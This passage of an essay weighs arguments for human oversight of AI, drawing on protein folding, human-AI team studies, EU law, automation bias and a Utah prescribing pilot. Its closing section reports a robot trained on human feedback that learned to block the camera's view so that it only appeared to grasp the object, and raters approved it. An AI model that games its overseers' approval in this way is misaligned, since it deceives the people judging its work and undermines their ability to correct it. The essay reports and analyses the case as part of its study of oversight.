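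### Protein folding after AlphaFold

Holzinger used protein folding as one of his examples in 2016. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. One standard way to predict the shape is to fit the chain to a known structure, which is NP-hard. He cited Foldit, an online game in which many players search for structures, as a good example of human help.

CASP is a contest held every two years in which groups predict protein structures that laboratories have not yet made public. Methods with human input won for much of its history, as Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 averaged 0.91 over 87 targets, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, according to *Protein Structure Prediction*, which lists 0.74 for the best of the other human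 groups it compares and 0.70 for the best automatic server. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* notes that AlphaFold2 entered "as a human group rather than a server", so the rules allowed people to intervene. Fully automatic versions have since removed most of the doubt about whether the method needs such intervention. In the 2024 contest, the 2025 paper reports, an automatic server that used AlphaFold methods had the best score of any single group on individual proteins.

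AlphaFold's success refutes the idea that a person has to guide the search because the problem is NP-hard. AlphaFold learned regularities in the proteins that nature actually produces, and this was enough even though it did not find a fast method for every possible chain. Its success also counts heavily against the claim that experts will always improve results, since their advantage in this case disappeared within a few years.

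AlphaFold still depended on people, who designed it and spent decades determining the structures it learned from. For RNA, a related molecule, deep learning is still no better than older methods, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is probably that far fewer known structures are available. But people collect data and design networks before learning begins, as in the supervised pipeline, so these examples don't show that anyone needs to step in during learning.

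Experts still seem to help where data are scarce. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* reports that automatic RNA predictions in the 2024 contest had improved but were "still inferior to human-guided modeling". For complexes of several proteins, one laboratory's expert group came first in the official ranking, while its automatic server came 23rd. *Structure Modeling Protocols for Protein Multimer and RNA in CASP16* describes how the experts used published literature and often built models by hand when AlphaFold's looked unsatisfactory.

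That gap probably overstates what expertise adds. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* explains that servers in CASP have 72 hours to submit a prediction, while human groups usually have two weeks and can see the servers' predictions. When complexes were scored on how accurately the contacts between proteins were predicted, an automatic server was the best single group there too.

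Another of the 2016 examples, in which Holzinger imagined people sorting the cars in a showroom, has aged better. A technician might group them by engine size, and a mother of three by how much luggage they hold. More data about the cars won't show which grouping is right, because that depends on the person's purpose. Even a much better AI system would need to find out that purpose from the person.

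### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the widest evidence. It combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. The experiments gave 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' $g$, which is roughly a difference in standard deviations.

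| Comparison | Effect ($g$) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI | −0.23 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain in creation tasks, such as writing, could be due to chance, although the difference between creation and decision tasks probably is not. Holzinger's examples are mostly decisions, such as diagnoses, where the combination tended to do worse than the better one alone.

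Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment by Cabrera and others that suggests why it matters whether the person or the AI system is more accurate alone. The system was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the system's help. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with help, which was still worse than the system alone. Perhaps people who are good at a task know better when to ignore the advice. If this pattern holds, an expert's involvement will more often reduce accuracy as models improve, unless experts and models also get better at working together.

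People might add more to an AI's decisions if they learned the right answer after each case. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed studies of people working with AI and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. When people had explanations from the AI but no feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone ($g = -0.31$). With both explanations and feedback it tended to do better ($g = 0.30$), though the estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no gain. None of the studies had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain the result. A radiologist who learns only years later whether a shadow was a tumour would also get much less practice with feedback than a volunteer sorting birds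 who is told the answer each time.

People and AI can also work separately, with a rule to combine their answers. *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* tested this with 40,762 sets of possible diagnoses from physicians and the answers of five language models, on 2,133 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than single physicians, groups of physicians, single models or groups of models. The paper attributes this to people and models making different kinds of errors. If two doctors and a model are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote between two possible answers is right about 90% of the time. If all three fail on the same cases, the vote is still right only 80% of the time.

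This is the best medical evidence here for the third premise, because the physicians added something even to a group of models. But the physicians were diagnosing written cases, with no patient to examine and no treatment to choose, and newer models may leave them fewer errors to correct. The evidence also supports a different arrangement from the one Holzinger usually describes, since nobody had to understand or edit a model. Outside medicine, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, found that human-led teams using AI were clearly better than AI-led teams at checking whether social-science results could be reproduced, but no better than people working without AI.

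### Choosing experiments

Holzinger's case for experts rests partly on their hunches about where to look. Research is a good test of these hunches because scientists can try only a few of the experiments they think of. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared AI models with 24 experts on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data. The expert or model chose the experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt had 40 hours on one AI chip.

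The baseline for each task was the best attempt from at least two human experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, so it would typically need about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The model's attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

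In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest measured how much the score varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated a run. The tasks also had quick, clear scores. When the researchers hid the scoring method from an earlier model on four tasks, its efficiency roughly halved, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The researchers did not test who is better at choosing a problem.

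*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50% and the researchers' estimated agreement was 77%. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so the benchmark can't show whether the researchers' choices were right.

The TasteVal result is the more serious challenge to Holzinger, because TasteVal measures what the experiments achieved. It shows that expert intuition is no longer a safe reason to prefer a person to choose experiments, at least when success is easy to measure. It leaves open whether experts could add something to the model, since they were not allowed to use AI in designing experiments and none worked with Opus 5.5. A mixed team might have combined the model's efficiency with the experts' caution about noise,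 or the experts might have overruled the model's better ideas.

A hospital may still want a doctor to make the final decision on a task where the model does better alone, for instance so that somebody is accountable for the diagnosis. Accuracy figures can show how many extra mistakes this causes, but not whether accountability is a good enough reason to accept them. In the hotel-review experiment, letting people make the final decision led to four more mistakes per hundred reviews. A hospital ought to know the equivalent number of missed tumours before it decides.

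## Responsibility and the limits of human oversight

Accountability is a weak reason to keep a doctor in charge of a model that is more accurate than she is if she only signs its results. Under Holzinger's fourth premise, she must also be able to understand, confirm or reject them.

### Power, understanding and liability

"A human is in control" can mean that a person has the power to change the outcome, that she understands enough to judge it, or that she is liable if it harms someone. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines human oversight in terms of power and understanding, with at least one person who actively monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, also require self-control and suitable intentions. An exhausted or indifferent doctor can have the information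 and authority she needs and still let an error through.

Suppose a doctor has one hour to sign 200 results from a diagnostic model. That leaves 18 seconds for each, but a proper check takes three minutes, so she could check 20 at most. Rejecting a result means filling in a form that takes ten minutes, and the wards expect all 200 results by the end of the hour. She signs everything. The patients would have received the same treatment if a timer had approved the results. Yet her name is on every one, and she may have to answer for the wrong ones even though she had neither the time to understand them nor any real power to stop them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash.

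Liability also doesn't have to fall on a doctor. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and doesn't require victims of a defective product to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. It is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can therefore answer for a fully automatic system, at least by paying compensation, but it cannot stop a wrong treatment at the bedside. Holzinger's premise has to rest mainly on the doctor's power and understanding if it is to justify keeping her involved.

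### The bank loan and the right to an explanation

Holzinger introduced his legal argument to scilog with an old joke. A customer asks for a loan, and the bank adviser looks at the screen and refuses. When the customer asks why, the adviser replies that the computer says so. The adviser is a human in the loop, but he can't explain the decision and apparently can't change it. Holzinger then said that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains "something like a right to explainability", so that a customer turned down by an autonomous system can ask about the criteria.

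Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR mentions an explanation of the individual decision only in a recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded in 2017 that people could demand only general information about how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, for instance to contest a decision, and that this amounts to a right to an explanation.

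The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the dispute in February 2025, in a ruling that supports Holzinger's cautious phrase "something like a right". A phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a copy of a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to Holzinger's what-if queries.

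The ruling supports his premise less than it may seem to. The right concerns decisions that a machine makes alone. A bank can't avoid it by having an adviser read out the refusal, because European regulators count human involvement only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. But the GDPR also allows some fully automatic decisions, for example when a contract requires them, as long as the customer can ask for a person to intervene afterwards. It therefore doesn't require a person to confirm every decision.

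### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is, for doctors, the closest legal counterpart to Holzinger's demand. Manufacturers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate", understand what a system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

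These rules concern power and understanding, as Holzinger's premise does, but they require less. A doctor may know that a model does badly on photographs from old cameras without knowing why it called a particular mole malignant. Article 14 does not clearly require the doctor to understand individual results in this way.

It also does not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including many diagnostic models. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

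AI medical devices might become exempt from the Act's high-risk requirements altogether. The Commission proposed this in December 2025, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains. But the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) reported in May that the amendment agreed for the AI Act itself had given these devices only the later date.

Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The missing standards matter for oversight because the law is vague about it. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, which examined drafts of the Act, found little in Article 14 about what would make oversight effective.

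### Can people do the job?

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology policy, thinks people mostly can't oversee algorithms effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and compared what they expect of people with experiments on how people use algorithms. People often followed bad advice, overrode good advice and judged the quality of predictions poorly. Green concluded that these policies don't protect anyone and also do harm, because they make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm. The agency can point to the official who has the final say, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

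In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* illustrates this temptation with two hospitals that use the same AI tool to plan treatments. One applies the plans automatically, while doctors at the other review them. Most patients would probably prefer the hospital with the doctors, and they would be right if the doctors catch errors. But if the doctors are like the one with 18 seconds per result, the patients are mistaken, and the hospital profits from their mistake.

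Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, makes such mistakes more likely. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to assess breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten X-rays but wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was right, all groups gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, and human judgment was most needed, the least experienced radiologists were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. The laboratory test may exaggerate the problem because no patient was at risk. It could also understate it, because a hospital would be unlikely to buy a system that was wrong 12 times in 40, and doctors who seldom see an error have less reason to look for one.

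Overseers can also make results worse by rejecting correct ones. Let $e$ be the share of results that the model gets wrong, $c$ the share of those errors that a doctor corrects, and $f$ the share of correct results that she changes for the worse. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

$$e\,c > (1-e)\,f.$$

A model that produces 10,000 results with an error rate of 2% gets 200 wrong and 9,800 right. A doctor who corrects half of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct results removes 100 errors and adds 98, so her work makes almost no difference. If a better model halves the error rate, she removes 50 errors and adds 99. Better models therefore need overseers who intervene less often and choose their cases better. However, this count treats all errors alike, and a doctor who mainly catches the fatal ones could still be well worth having.

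The person overseeing an AI may also lose the skill she needs. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, followed four Polish clinics that introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The clinics then did some examinations with AI and some without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

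The study was observational, so AI may not be the cause. The clinics did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, and busier doctors may have been less careful. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex, but this doesn't rule out workload. If the effect is real, it complicates Holzinger's case, because a doctor who uses AI as he recommends would gradually become a worse judge of it. Regular work without AI might preserve her skill, but some patients would then go without a useful tool.

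### Better interfaces, training and authority

Defenders of oversight reply that most of these failures come from bad working conditions. *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop*, a review of health care and AI development, concludes that meaningful oversight requires more than nominal review, including things like good interface design and training. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, recommends fixed procedures for overriding a system and staff with the authority and technical means to switch it off. For the doctor with 200 results, better conditions would mean fewer results per hour and a button to reject a result with one click.

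Some evidence suggests that a different interface helps. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that make people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), they report that people relied less on wrong advice with these designs than with ordinary explanations, though the problem did not disappear. People also tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Holzinger's causability scale relies on users' ratings, so it could favour designs that help less.

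Training alone seems less promising, since the most experienced radiologists still followed most of the wrong suggestions. Authority is necessary but is little help to someone who can't tell which results to reject. The review of health care and AI development also lists cognitive load, alert fatigue and the lack of good measures of effectiveness as open problems. Hospitals could adapt a method from airport security, where software inserts images of fake weapons into luggage scans and records how many the staff notice. A hospital that mixed known errors into the AI's results, and removed them before they reached a patient, would learn its doctors' value of $c$.

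Green wants agencies to produce such evidence before they rely on human oversight. Holzinger similarly thinks developers should have to justify using black boxes, and it would be consistent to ask the same of a hospital that keeps a doctor in the loop as a safeguard. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the AI Act, likewise treats oversight as necessary but objects to the assumptions behind it, including those about human judgement.

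### What Holzinger conceded in 2025

Holzinger no longer defends complete oversight everywhere. He wrote *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?* with Kurt Zatloukal and Heimo Müller for a special issue on AI in the life sciences. They argue that the complexity of large neural networks and generative AI undermines people's ability to understand results and make decisions. They consider explainable AI, human-in-the-loop systems and regulation as remedies, but find limits in each. They conclude that complete oversight "may no longer be viable in certain contexts". They think targeted human intervention and trustworthy design can still preserve accountability and safety, but see an urgent need for several disciplines to rethink how oversight works.

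This concession changes the fourth premise. A doctor who checks one result in ten can't confirm or reject the other nine, so she can answer for how the hospital chooses and checks results, but not for each diagnosis. A contract can easily preserve accountability in the sense of liability, but safety depends on whether the doctor sees the right cases.

An obvious method is to send the doctor the results the model is least certain about. If 200 of 10,000 results are wrong and she has time to check 1,000, a random selection would contain about 20 errors. If the model is usually uncertain when it is wrong, the 1,000 least certain results might contain 160. If she corrects half the errors she sees, she would then remove 80 instead of 10. The 40 errors outside this selection would reach patients without a doctor seeing them, because the model was confident in those results. A new camera can produce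 many errors of this kind. Selective oversight therefore works best when the model is already robust, so the fourth premise depends partly on the second.

Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger have also proposed controllability as an alternative to trustworthiness for complex AI systems.

### Prescriptions in Utah

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 uses selective oversight. An AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

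The physician can do less at each stage. She can prevent a wrong prescription for the 50th patient, but she can only correct one for the 300th, perhaps after the patient has started using the cream. She will probably never see a wrong prescription for the 5,000th, although she may notice a pattern and have the company change the system.

The early stages can reveal common faults but will often miss rare ones. A fault that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of turning up among the first 100 patients and a 39% chance among the first 500. Larger weekly samples can reveal more. If the system treats 400 patients a week and the physician checks the prescriptions of 20, any single wrong prescription has a 5% chance of being checked. If 1% of prescriptions have the same fault, ten weeks of samples have an 87% chance of including at least one, but by then about 40 patients will have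 received a faulty prescription. That may be acceptable for a mild skin cream but would not be for chemotherapy.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for the company for twelve months and is explicitly not an endorsement. Patients who suffer physical harm can still take legal action against the company under any law that the agreement does not waive, so the company can still be held liable after the physician has stopped approving individual prescriptions. The service starts at $4.99 a month, which would pay for very little of a physician's time, so there is a commercial reason to loosen the review as well as a medical one.

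The pilot is too new to show whether the arrangement is safe. Its design improves on Holzinger's general premise by tying the amount of human control to experience with the system. But the thresholds of 100 and 500 are numbers of patients, and the number of errors would be a better basis for reducing that control.

### When the system has the wrong goal

The dangers Holzinger discusses in his 2021 essay are that a model makes errors, treats people unfairly or can't be understood. *Research Frontiers in Machine Learning & Knowledge Extraction*, the agenda he co-wrote in December 2025, adds misalignment, in which a technically competent system behaves in ways people don't intend. Holzinger and his co-authors trace this to incomplete or ambiguous instructions, values that drift over time and attackers who exploit weaknesses. They expect the problem to become more pressing as systems become more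 capable and autonomous.

Human involvement is only one of the safeguards they propose. Others include robust training, methods for interpreting models, ethical values built into the system and close supervision while it runs. They also want systems to defer to an expert when uncertainty is high or safety margins are narrow, and to switch to a safe mode when the uncertainty becomes too great. People have a more modest and more realistic role here than in the 2021 essay.

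Having a system defer to an expert when it is uncertain works if its uncertainty is a good guide to danger, but a misaligned system might be quite certain about how to reach the wrong goal. Oversight also becomes harder when a system learns to obtain people's approval. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp an object by having people choose the better of two video clips. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and people approved. They could reject the clips but couldn't see depth well enough to judge them, so the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to see.
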